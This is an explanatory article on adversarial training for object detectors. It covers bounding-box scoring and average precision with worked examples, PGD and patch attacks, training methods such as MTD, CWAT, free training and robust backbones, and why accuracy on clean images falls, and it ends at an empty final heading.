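# Adversarial training for object detectors: telling real robustness from weaker attacks

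## What does an object detector produce, and how is it attacked?

An object detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and lists the objects in it, each with its position and name. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians and road signs, and surveillance systems use them to find people. Researchers have shown many ways to alter an image so that a detector misses a pedestrian, mislabels a stop sign or reports objects that are not there, and the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. The best-studied defence is adversarial training, in which the developer alters training images in the same ways and trains the detector to answer correctly on them. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, rate it the most effective defence so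 far.

In published tests, attacks usually succeed less often against adversarially trained detectors. These detectors also usually do worse on ordinary images. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how researchers score a detector and how strong their attacks were.

### Boxes, classes and scores

For each object, a detector outputs a bounding box (four numbers that define a rectangle), a class from a fixed list and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Some detectors also output an objectness score, the estimated probability that the box contains any object. The classes come from the training data. Most experiments use one of two public image collections, Pascal VOC (20 classes) or COCO (80 classes).

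The network has two main parts, a backbone and a detection head. The backbone turns the pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that represent edges, textures and parts of objects. Developers usually start with a backbone already trained for image classification, the simpler task of naming what a picture shows. The detection head converts the feature maps into boxes and scores.

Detectors have different heads, which affects how they can be attacked. A one-stage detector such as YOLO, SSD or RetinaNet predicts boxes and classes in a single pass, which makes it fast. A two-stage detector, such as the standard Faster R-CNN, first uses a region proposal network to find regions likely to contain an object, then classifies and refines each proposal. DETR and its successors predict the set of boxes directly using a transformer, the network design behind today's language models. An attack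 that targets the region proposal network can't be applied directly to YOLO, which doesn't have one.

Most detectors without a transformer produce several overlapping boxes for each object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. For each class, it keeps the box with the highest score, discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this on the remaining boxes. DETR-type detectors don't use this step because their training pairs each real object with a single prediction (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*).

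### Average precision, worked by hand

Scoring begins with a decision on whether a predicted box is close enough to the true one. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the two boxes share by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\mathrm{area}(B_{\text{predicted}} \cap B_{\text{true}})}{\mathrm{area}(B_{\text{predicted}} \cup B_{\text{true}})}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side has an IoU of only 0.5, which was the pass mark in the Pascal VOC competition. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, explains that the scoring software went through the boxes of each class from highest to lowest confidence and matched each to a real object that it overlapped sufficiently. Each object could be matched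 only once, so five boxes on one car counted as one correct detection and four false ones.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of the real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence cut-off lets more boxes through, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision tends to fall. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one number.

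In a small example, a test set contains four cars, A to D, and a detector outputs five boxes labelled "car". A box must have an IoU of at least 0.5 with a car to count as a match.

| Rank | Score | What the box covers | IoU | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | car A | 0.92 | correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | car B | 0.81 | correct | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
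| 3 | 0.75 | a rubbish skip | 0 | false | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | car C | 0.62 | correct | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.30 | car A again | 0.55 | false | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

To each level of recall the calculation assigns the best precision that the detector reaches at that recall or any higher one. AP is the area under the resulting steps. Here the value is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and 0 beyond that, since no cut-off brings up car D:

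$$\mathrm{AP} = 0.50 \times 1.00 + 0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.6875$$

Papers usually multiply by 100 and would print 68.8.

Halving all five scores doesn't change their order, so every precision and recall in the table stays the same, and AP is still 0.6875. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, list among AP's weaknesses that the scores can take any values as long as their order is the same. But a system that displays only boxes with scores above 0.5 would show four boxes before the change and none after it.

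If the skip's score rises from 0.75 to 0.99 and all other scores keep their original values, a false box ranks first, although no box has moved and the detector still finds three cars. The best precision at any recall drops to 0.75, and AP drops to 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The second box on car A does not lower AP, because false detections ranked below the last correct one have no effect on it. In a real test, the ranking pools the boxes of one class from all images, so an attack that lowers scores more on some images than on others can change AP.

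Detectors with the same AP can also behave quite differently. Oksuz and colleagues constructed three detectors with an AP of exactly 0.5. One found half of the objects and made no false detections, another found every object but added a near-duplicate box to each, and the third was between the two.

AP at the single IoU threshold of 0.5 is called AP50. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the stricter COCO version, which takes the precision at 101 evenly spaced levels of recall, repeats this at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and averages over the thresholds and categories. In the example, car C's box passes at the three loosest thresholds, car B's at seven and car A's at nine. AP is therefore about 0.69 at the first three thresholds, 0.50 at the next four, 0.25 at the next two and 0 at the last. The average is 0.46, compared with an AP50 of 0.69 for the same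 five boxes. An attack that only loosens the boxes can lower the COCO figure considerably without changing AP50.

### Perturbations, budgets and projected gradient descent

An adversarial perturbation is a pattern δ that an attacker adds to an image x to make the model err on x + δ. When the pattern covers the whole image, the attack is usually limited by a budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. On the scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets a value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128. A budget of 4 can be enough to fool an undefended image classifier. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph that a network correctly labelled "robin" with 98.23 per cent confidence. After changes of at most 4 per pixel value, the same network mislabelled it.

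Attacks with the same stated budget, ε, can differ in how much they change an image. Winter and colleagues compared three attacks on detectors and found that one enforces ε as a strict limit on the finished image, while another applies it only to each step of the calculation. The third, with ε set to 5, produced changes as large as 7.

Within the budget, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most increases the loss, the number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work on robust classifiers. Each step updates the image as follows:

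$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here L is the loss, θ is the model's weights, and y is the correct answer. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, plus or minus, and the step size α sets how far the value moves. 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection Π moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge.

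torchattacks, a widely used software library, has default settings that correspond to a budget of 8, a step size of 2, ten steps and a random starting point inside the budget. Ten steps of 2 could carry a value 20 levels away, so the projection has real work to do. With a single step as large as the whole budget and no random start, the procedure becomes the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is cheaper and generally weaker.

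PGD owes its reputation to an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were close together, without outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. Their models classified handwritten digits and very small photographs, with one answer per image and one loss. A description of a PGD attack on a detector is incomplete unless it specifies which loss the attack raises.

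Training an object detector normally minimises a weighted sum of three losses, and an attacker can raise the whole sum or just one part of it. The classification loss is large when the detector gives the correct class a low probability. Its usual form, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it grows from 0.1 to 2.3 as the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The localisation loss measures how far the predicted box's coordinates are from the true box's. One common version, smooth L1, squares small errors and counts large ones in proportion to their size. The objectness loss penalises a low objectness score where there is an object and a high one where there is only background.

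### What the attacker wants to happen

An attack that raises the whole summed loss makes some objects disappear, changes the class of others, and adds false boxes, without targeting any one of these errors. An attacker who wants a particular kind of error needs a more specific loss.

To make objects vanish, the attacker lowers the objectness scores of the candidate boxes, or the class scores in detectors that have no separate objectness. To change labels, the attacker replaces the correct class in the loss with a chosen wrong one and minimises the loss. To create false objects, the attacker raises the scores of boxes on empty background. Daedalus, an attack of this last kind, shrinks the predicted boxes until they hardly overlap, so NMS discards few of them and the output fills with false detections.

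These outcomes affect AP differently. Vanished objects lower recall. A changed label causes two errors, a missed object in one class and a false box in another. False objects lower AP only if they score higher than correct detections, as the skip did in the worked example. Many papers therefore also report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, but the definitions of an attempt and a success vary between papers.

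### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute exact gradients, which basic PGD requires. An attacker without this access can compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Surveys also describe grey-box attacks, where the attacker knows some things about the model, such as its architecture, but lacks the weights.

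Transfer attacks, which use images computed on another model, are usually weaker than white-box attacks. One adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept 46 per cent accuracy on small photographs under their strongest white-box attack, but more than 64 per cent under transfer attacks. For detectors, the attack's strength also depends on how much the two models differ. Winter and colleagues found that modern attacks transferred poorly to transformer-based detectors. A detector may therefore withstand a transfer attack without being especially robust.

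An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and aimed at it. For instance, some defences check whether the reported objects plausibly belong together and flag unlikely combinations. Nguyen and colleagues describe two attacks, ADC and ZQA, that pass such checks by choosing false labels that normally occur together. The checks would have caught an ordinary mislabelling attack, which would have made the defence look better than it was. Full access to the weights alone does not make an attack adaptive, because the attacker may still follow a standard recipe that is poorly suited to the defended model.

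### Whole images and patches

Attacks with a per-pixel budget assume that the attacker can alter the digital image before it reaches the detector. In a patch attack, the attacker doesn't try to hide the change. They choose one region, often on the object itself, set the pixels inside it almost freely, and leave the rest untouched. The size of the patch limits the attack, as ε does for per-pixel attacks.

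Patches can also be used in the physical world, and several groups have designed clothing or printed patterns that hide a person from a detector. Such a pattern must keep working as the light, distance and camera angle change, so the attacker simulates many of these changes and optimises the average loss over them, a technique known as expectation over transformation. A pattern meant for many scenes also needs many training images, whereas a whole-image attacker can compute a new perturbation for each image. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that two-stage detectors are harder to attack than one-stage ones. They connect this with how much of the image each feature depends on, which is less in Faster R-CNN than in YOLOv4, so a local disturbance affects fewer features.

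### The question

An attack can succeed less often after adversarial training even if the detector has not become more robust. Suppose that training lowers a detector's clean AP, the average precision on unaltered images, from 60 to 50, and that an attack that used to hide 80 of every 100 cars now hides 30. The new detector may miss the hardest cars even without an attack, so the result depends on whether those cars are counted. The tester may also have reused attack images computed against the old detector. Or the new detector's gradients may steer PGD in the wrong direction, so that it fails to find damaging images that still exist, which is known as gradient masking.

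## How is a detector trained to withstand attacks?

Adversarial training came to object detectors from image classification, where Mądry and colleagues had stated it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each training image x with correct answer y, the maximisation searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss L the most. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel value may change by more than the budget ε. The minimisation adjusts the weights θ to make this worst loss small on average (𝔼) over the training data 𝒟. Ordinary training minimises L(θ, x, y), the loss on the unaltered image.

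For a classifier, y is a single label. For a detector it is a list of K objects, each with a class yᵢ and a box bᵢ, and the detection loss adds up the errors on all of them:

$$L_{\text{det}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{\text{cls}}(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{\text{reg}}(\hat{b}_i, b_i)$$

The hats mark the detector's predictions, ℓ_cls is the classification loss and ℓ_reg is the localisation loss. Detectors with a separate objectness score add a third sum. Replacing L with L_det gives the simplest form of adversarial training for detectors. The true boxes and classes still apply because changing each pixel by a few intensity levels does not move any object, so no new annotation is needed.

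### One training step

When PGD is the training attack, each training step starts with a small batch of images. The training program holds the weights fixed and runs perhaps ten rounds of PGD on every image. It then runs the detector on the attacked images, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and changes the weights to lower the loss. Because the weights are now slightly different, the program computes new attacks for the next batch.

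Each round of the attack takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as a step of ordinary training. A training step with a K-round attack therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary step, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, a classifier took 780 minutes to train normally and 5,418 minutes with a seven-round attack.

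Using fewer rounds takes less compute but is risky. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with an attack, and the model learns to withstand that attack. Shafahi and colleagues note that classifiers trained on single-step attacks such as FGSM resist other single-step attacks but not PGD. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, still lists FGSM training as prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which a model continues to resist the single-step attack while its robustness to stronger attacks collapses.

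### Which loss should the training attack raise?

A classifier usually has one loss, and the attack raises the same number that the weight update lowers. With a detector, the training attack can raise the classification loss, the localisation loss, their sum, or some other combination. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, make this choice visible by writing the two losses separately:

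$$\delta^{\star} \in \arg\max_{\delta} L_{\text{atk}}(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{det}}(\theta, x+\delta^{\star}, y)\right]$$

This is the original min-max problem only if L_atk and L_det are the same. The choice matters because robustness gained against one attack may not carry over to another. For example, *AdROD* (2026) tested detectors on attacked stop signs in driving scenes, and a detector trained on attacks against people did noticeably worse than one trained on attacks against stop signs. However, the types of patch used in training also differed more from the test patch for the first detector than for the second.

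The simplest attack to train against raises L_det itself, but a step that raises the total can lower either its classification or its localisation loss. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) tested attacks on each loss, using a single step with a budget of 8 on an SSD detector, and measured class accuracy and box IoU separately, before NMS. Attacking either loss damaged both results, as expected, since both tasks use the features of one backbone. But the gradients of the two losses differed in size and often in direction. Suppose that raising a certain pixel value would increase the classification loss at a rate of 0.03 and decrease the localisation loss at a rate of 0.02. The summed gradient is 0.01, and because PGD keeps only the sign, it raises the pixel value by a full step, which reduces the localisation loss.

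Their multi-task method, MTD, avoids the sum while it computes the attack. From a random starting point x̃ within the budget, it takes one full-size step for each task:

$$x_{\text{cls}} = \Pi\left(\tilde{x} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L_{\text{cls}}\right), \qquad x_{\text{loc}} = \Pi\left(\tilde{x} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L_{\text{loc}}\right)$$

Π is the same projection as in PGD. The program runs the detector on both attacked images and keeps the one with the higher total loss:

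$$x_{\text{MTD}} = \arg\max_{x' \in \{x_{\text{cls}},\, x_{\text{loc}}\}} L_{\text{det}}(\theta, x', y)$$

The weight update then uses L_det on that image. Zhang and Wang's own test on Pascal VOC used an attack that raised the classification loss. The MTD detector reached an AP50 of 29.1 under this attack, compared with 18.3 for a detector trained on the plain sum.

Later papers do not always mean exactly this procedure by MTD. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, write it as an attack that raises the larger of the two losses for each object:

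$$L_{\text{MTD}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \max\left\{\ell_{\text{cls}}(\hat{y}_i, y_i),\; \ell_{\text{reg}}(\hat{b}_i, b_i)\right\}$$

Under this formula, one image can contain a car attacked through its class and a dog attacked through its box, whereas the 2019 algorithm picks one task for the whole image.

*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) also uses SSD, but focuses on the balance between objects. SSD lays thousands of template boxes over an image and matches a template to an object when the two overlap enough. The plain loss averages over all the matched templates. Suppose an image shows a dining table and several chairs, with 18 templates matched to chairs and two to the table. The chairs then account for 90 per cent of the loss, and an attack can raise the loss substantially without affecting the table. A single object can also dominate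 the loss, because the classification loss has no upper limit.

Class-aware training, or CWAT, changes the attack loss in two ways:

$$L_{\text{CWAT}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\left[\min\left(\ell_{\text{cls}}^{(c,j)},\,6\right)+\min\left(\ell_{\text{reg}}^{(c,j)},\,6\right)\right]$$

C is the number of classes in the image and n_c the number of templates matched to class c. In the example, the chairs and the table now each account for half of the loss. The cap of 6 stops the attack from using its budget on an object the detector already fails to recognize. At a classification loss of 6, the detector gives the correct class a probability of about 0.25 per cent. Above the cap the gradient is zero, so further steps raise the loss only on other objects. The weight update still uses the ordinary detection loss, without class weights.

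The class weighting helped where images contain many classes. On COCO, under a ten-step attack on the classification loss, CWAT reached an AP50 of 14.2, compared with 10.0 for a version that capped the losses but did not weight the classes. On Pascal VOC, where most images contain few classes, the weighting did not help: CWAT scored 22.4 and the unweighted version 22.9.

MTD and CWAT are now mainly of historical interest. Li and colleagues trained SSD and Faster R-CNN detectors with the plain loss, MTD and CWAT, then attacked them using smaller PGD steps than earlier papers had used. For a given detector and attack, AP50 differed by at most 1.4 points across the three methods.

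### "Free" adversarial training, line by line

An attack with ten rounds discards nearly everything that it computes. Each backward pass could also deliver the gradient for the weights, but PGD training uses only the pixel gradient until the last pass. Shafahi and colleagues designed an algorithm that uses both gradients every time. In the version for detectors by Li and colleagues, it runs as follows:

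1. Load the starting weights θ and set the perturbation δ to zero.
2. Take the next batch of images x.
3. Add δ to the images, run the detector and compute L_det.
4. Make one backward pass, which gives the gradient g_θ for the weights and the gradient g_x for the pixels.
5. Use g_θ to update the weights, so that the loss falls.
6. Use g_x to update the perturbation, so that the loss rises: δ ← clip(δ + ε · sgn(g_x), −ε, ε).
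7. Repeat lines 3 to 6 until the batch has had m turns. Then go back to line 2 with the current δ.

Without line 7, each image would get only one attack step per visit. Replaying the batch m times lets the perturbation build up. To keep the total work the same, the algorithm divides the number of epochs (complete passes over the training data) by m. With m = 4, 24 epochs become six, and each batch gets four weight updates in a row.

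The attack is coarser than PGD because its step is as large as the whole budget. With ε = 8, a pixel's perturbation goes from 0 to 8 or −8 on the first turn. If the gradient keeps its sign, clipping holds the value there, and if the sign changes, the value returns to 0. The perturbation at each pixel is therefore always −8, 0 or 8. It is also out of date, since g_x in line 6 was computed with the weights from before the update in line 5. On the first turn of a new batch, δ also comes from different images.

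These shortcuts did little harm in the published comparisons. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues trained a classifier with m = 8 in 785 minutes, almost the same time as ordinary training. It kept 46.8 per cent accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8 per cent for a classifier trained with seven-step PGD for 5,418 minutes. They also checked for gradient masking by plotting the loss around two test images. The loss changed most in the direction of the gradient, as it should without masking, though two images are a small sample.

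For detectors, the most direct comparison is by Li and colleagues, who trained Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC with free training and with PGD training. Free training with four replays (m = 4) gave an AP50 of 69.7 on clean images and 32.2 under a 20-step attack on the classification loss with a budget of 8. Training with ten PGD rounds gave 68.9 and 32.4. The number of replays mattered more than the choice of method. With m = 2, the detector scored 75.7 on clean images but only 25.7 under attack, and with m = 6 it scored lower than with m = 4 on both.

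The reported training time of full PGD, "20×", is relative to the standard object-detection schedule, "1×", which here is 12 epochs. The free-training run used the 2× schedule of 24 epochs. Ten PGD rounds at each step of a 2× schedule make 20×, so the full PGD run most likely took about ten times as long as the free one, not twenty.

Free training saves the most computation when the attack and the weight update use the same loss, because one backward pass can then compute both gradients. Chen and colleagues combined free training with CWAT, again with m = 4, but CWAT attacks one loss and trains on another, so their algorithm needs a second backward pass. Free training is also still used for classifiers, including all the adversarially trained models in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

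### Starting from a robust backbone

CWAT and RobustDet, a 2022 method, started from a backbone pre-trained on clean images, as is usual. Zhang and Wang trained their detectors from scratch. In all these cases, the network was first exposed to attacks during detection training.

Li and colleagues start with a backbone that has already been adversarially trained as a classifier on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Several research groups have published such backbones for download. The developer attaches the detection head and fine-tunes the whole detector on attacked images, using free training with m = 4. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, is AdamW. The learning rate, which sets the size of those changes, is ten times smaller for the backbone than for the rest of the detector. The method doesn't change the detector's structure.

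They argue that a backbone trained on clean images is itself easy to fool, and that disturbances should be suppressed early because they tend to grow from layer to layer. Adversarial training also needs a lot of data, and detection datasets are small. The usual Pascal VOC training set has 16,551 images. The slower learning rate is meant to preserve the backbone's robustness while the untrained head learns at its normal speed. They use AdamW for a more practical reason, which is that modern detectors such as DETR tend to use it, although work on robust classifiers had favoured stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older and simpler rule.

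Their experiments with Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC let us judge these reasons separately. The last column gives AP50 under the same 20-step attack on the classification loss, with a perturbation budget of 8.

| Backbone's earlier training | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | Attacked AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet, then clean VOC detection | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
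| Clean ImageNet, then clean VOC detection | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial ImageNet | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Adversarial ImageNet | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Adversarial ImageNet | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Adversarial ImageNet | SGD | one tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| Adversarial ImageNet | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

At the full learning rate, the robust backbone alone adds ten points under attack with SGD but only about one with AdamW. With AdamW, clean AP50 is also no better than with the ordinary backbone. Fine-tuning with AdamW at that rate apparently destroys most of what the backbone had learned. Freezing the backbone prevents this and recovers nearly all of the gain, and slow fine-tuning adds a little more. The exact rate matters little as long as it is low. AP50 under attack was 30.0 or higher at every rate tested from zero to a tenth of the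 full rate, but fell to 28.5 at a fifth. At the slow rate, AdamW contributes about one point.

Li and colleagues tested whether the gain came simply from the extra training involved in adversarially pre-training the backbone. They fine-tuned detectors with ordinary backbones on schedules of up to 10×, five times as long as the recipe's 2×. Robustness improved slightly, then levelled off well below the recipe's result. Producing a robust backbone usually takes three or four times as long as ordinary pre-training, but it only has to be done once, and anyone who downloads a published backbone can skip it.

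### Fresh attacks and stored ones

PGD training, MTD, CWAT and free training all compute attacks during training, against the current weights or weights one update old. A cheaper approach is to attack the undefended detector once, save the altered images with their original labels, and train on them. If θ₀ stands for the undefended detector's weights and δ₀ for the perturbation computed against them, the objective becomes:

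$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{det}}(\theta, x+\delta_0, y)\right]$$

If the adversarial images are computed once, against the weights θ₀, and then reused, there is no inner maximisation and the detector is simply training on a fixed set of unusual images. As its weights θ move away from θ₀, the stored images become transfer attacks from an outdated model. The detector can learn to cope with the patterns in these images while new ones, computed against its current weights, still fool it. Testing it on more images from the same stored set would not reveal this problem.

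Training on stored images is still attractive for patch attacks, because optimising a patch over many scenes can take a long time. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* introduces a collection of 94,000 images with 94 types of patches and reports that it can improve existing defences by about 15 per cent. The variety of patches partly makes up for not optimising new ones against the detector during training, at least when an attack resembles something in the collection.

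Some researchers recompute the attack between training runs. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) optimises a patch against YOLOv10, trains the detector on it, then repeats the process against the hardened detector. Later patches also worked better against other detectors than early ones did, and adversarial training alone did not harden YOLOv10 enough against them. Even a single new attack after training is a useful test. *IPG* (2025), which trains detectors on patches from its own generator, includes such a test and reports the results separately from those on the training patches.

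### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly kept the basic procedure and changed the training attack or the network. *PBCAT* (2025) combines patches with perturbations over the whole image and uses ideas from free training to keep the computation close to that of standard training. It takes its training strategy from an earlier method for whole-image perturbations, which *PBCAT* calls AdvOD.

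*ARMOR* (2026), a method for aerial images, masks the background using the bounding boxes and puts random patches on the objects, so it needs neither an optimised attack nor extra labels. It is intended for sites with few training images, where the detector might otherwise memorise its training attacks. Because the patches are random, the training does not minimise a worst-case loss even approximately, and the only evidence of robustness comes from attacks made after training. *ARMOR* reports good results against such attacks, including some designed with knowledge of the defence.

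Lébé and colleagues changed the network. They built an SSD detector, LipSSD, mostly from layers that cannot amplify a disturbance. Such layers satisfy a Lipschitz condition:

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \le \Lambda\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The output of g can change by at most Λ times the size of the input change. Size here means the square root of the summed squares, whereas for most of the attacks above it means the largest change to any one pixel. The limits of successive layers multiply, so a chain of layers with Λ = 1 also has a limit of 1. Not every layer of LipSSD has this limit. One pooling layer has a limit of 3, and the part of the head that predicts the boxes has none, because it is unclear how well constrained networks can predict coordinates.

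The constraint works without adversarial training, but the two can be combined. On Pascal VOC, an adversarially trained LipSSD scored up to 15 AP50 points higher than an adversarially trained SSD under attacks not used to train either model. But the constraint's special layers cannot use existing pre-trained weights, so a developer cannot simply add it to the robust-backbone recipe. Lébé and colleagues did not cover transformers, because there is no settled way yet to limit their attention layers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other.

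Attention alone does not protect a detector. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) reports that DETR and its variants are vulnerable even to basic attacks. Ordinary adversarial training also works on these models. Li and colleagues applied their recipe unchanged to DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, on COCO. Under an attack on the classification loss with a budget of 4, the detector reached an AP50 of 27.7, compared with 18.4 after adversarial training with an ordinary backbone.

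Much less is known about open-vocabulary detectors, which find objects from a written description instead of a fixed list of classes. *Robust Onion* (2026) examines how they cope with visual noise and bad weather, and finds that exchanging backbone layers can help, but these disturbances are not designed to exploit a model's weaknesses, as attacks are. There seems to be no established adversarial-training method for these detectors. Unlike with a fixed list of classes, the developer would have to choose which descriptions to use in the training attack, because the classification loss depends on them. Robustness with those descriptions may not extend to others.

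## Why does accuracy on ordinary images fall?

Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN detector reached a clean AP50 of 80.4 on Pascal VOC after standard training. Plain adversarial training with a budget of 8 and an ordinary backbone lowered this to 58.5. Using a robust backbone raised it to 69.7, recovering about half of the loss. The losses on COCO, with a budget of 4, were about as large. The table gives clean AP50 throughout. FCOS is another one-stage detector.

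| Detector and dataset | Undefended | Adversarial training, ordinary backbone | Adversarial training, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, VOC | 76.2 | 54.8 | 58.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 80.4 | 58.5 | 69.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 62.2 | 41.2 | 49.3 |
| FCOS, COCO | 60.9 | 35.6 | 46.6 |
| DN-DETR, COCO | 61.9 | 44.8 | 49.1 |

Zhang and Wang noted the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary images in 2019. *Object Detectors in the Open Environment*, a 2024 survey, calls it a central theme of adversarial training for detectors. Researchers have proposed several causes, some better supported than others.

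### Small objects and loose boxes

COCO also reports AP by object size. Small objects cover less than 32 × 32 pixels and large ones more than 96 × 96. For Faster R-CNN, clean AP averaged over the ten IoU thresholds was as follows:

| Object size | Undefended | Ordinary backbone | Robust backbone | Share lost with robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.3 | 13.1 | 15.0 | 38% |
| Medium | 44.1 | 26.3 | 32.4 | 27% |
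| Large | 52.6 | 31.9 | 40.7 | 23% |

Large objects lose the most AP points, but small objects lose the largest share of their original AP. The robust backbone also helps small objects least, recovering only 1.9 of the 11.2 points lost, compared with 8.8 of the 20.7 lost on large objects. FCOS and DN-DETR show a similar pattern. Overall AP therefore understates the loss in accuracy for a system that has to detect distant pedestrians.

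The predicted boxes also fit the objects less closely. With the robust backbone, Faster R-CNN's AP50 falls by 21 per cent, but its AP at the stricter IoU threshold of 0.75 falls by 28 per cent, from 44.0 to 31.6.

### Conflicting updates

One proposed cause is that training on clean images moves the weights in a different direction from training on attacked images. The main evidence comes from Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), who introduced RobustDet in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*. They took an SSD detector already trained with MTD, trained it a little further on one batch of images, and measured how the loss changed on another batch. Training on clean images lowered the loss on most other clean images but raised it on most attacked images. Training on attacked images raised the loss on most clean images, and this second effect was larger.

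They also compared the gradients that the two kinds of image produce for the weights, layer by layer:

$$R = \frac{g_{\text{clean}}^{\top}\, g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|^2}$$

R is zero when the gradients are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions. Dong and colleagues expected values near zero in a robust detector, since it should already have learned whatever the two kinds of image have in common. Instead, R was high in many layers and sometimes negative in the first few. They read both results as interference, but only the negative values clearly support this. A small weight update of size η along the attacked images' gradient changes the clean loss as follows:

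$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{adv}}) \approx L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{clean}}^{\top}\, g_{\text{adv}}$$

When the product of the gradients is positive, the update lowers both losses.

The loss-change experiment is more convincing, but it shows only that a conflict exists and doesn't identify the cause. Suppose a developer trains on a mixture of clean and attacked images until the total loss stops falling. The average gradients for the two kinds of image must then cancel out, so any step that lowers the loss on one kind raises it on the other. This would happen whatever the reason for the trade-off.

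*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two explanations from research on classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues argue that accuracy and robustness necessarily conflict for certain distributions of data. Ilyas and colleagues argue that classifiers rely on features that predict the class but that a small perturbation can change. For example, a faint texture may help a network recognise a cat in ordinary photographs, but an attacker can erase it or add it to a picture of a dog. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore the texture, so it makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs where the texture would have helped. This could also explain the heavy losses on small objects, which offer few other cues, but the published comparisons of detectors do not test that.

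The conflict seems to be worse for classifying objects than for locating them. In figures that Dong and colleagues take from Zhang and Wang, an undefended SSD detector had a clean AP50 of 77.5, compared with 51.9 for one trained on localisation attacks and 46.7 for one trained on classification attacks. RobustDet, which processes clean and attacked images with partly separate weights, kept a clean AP50 of 75.4. However, Li and colleagues found almost no robustness when they attacked it again, so its high clean accuracy is not strong evidence for the conflict theory.

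### Too few images, or forgotten training?

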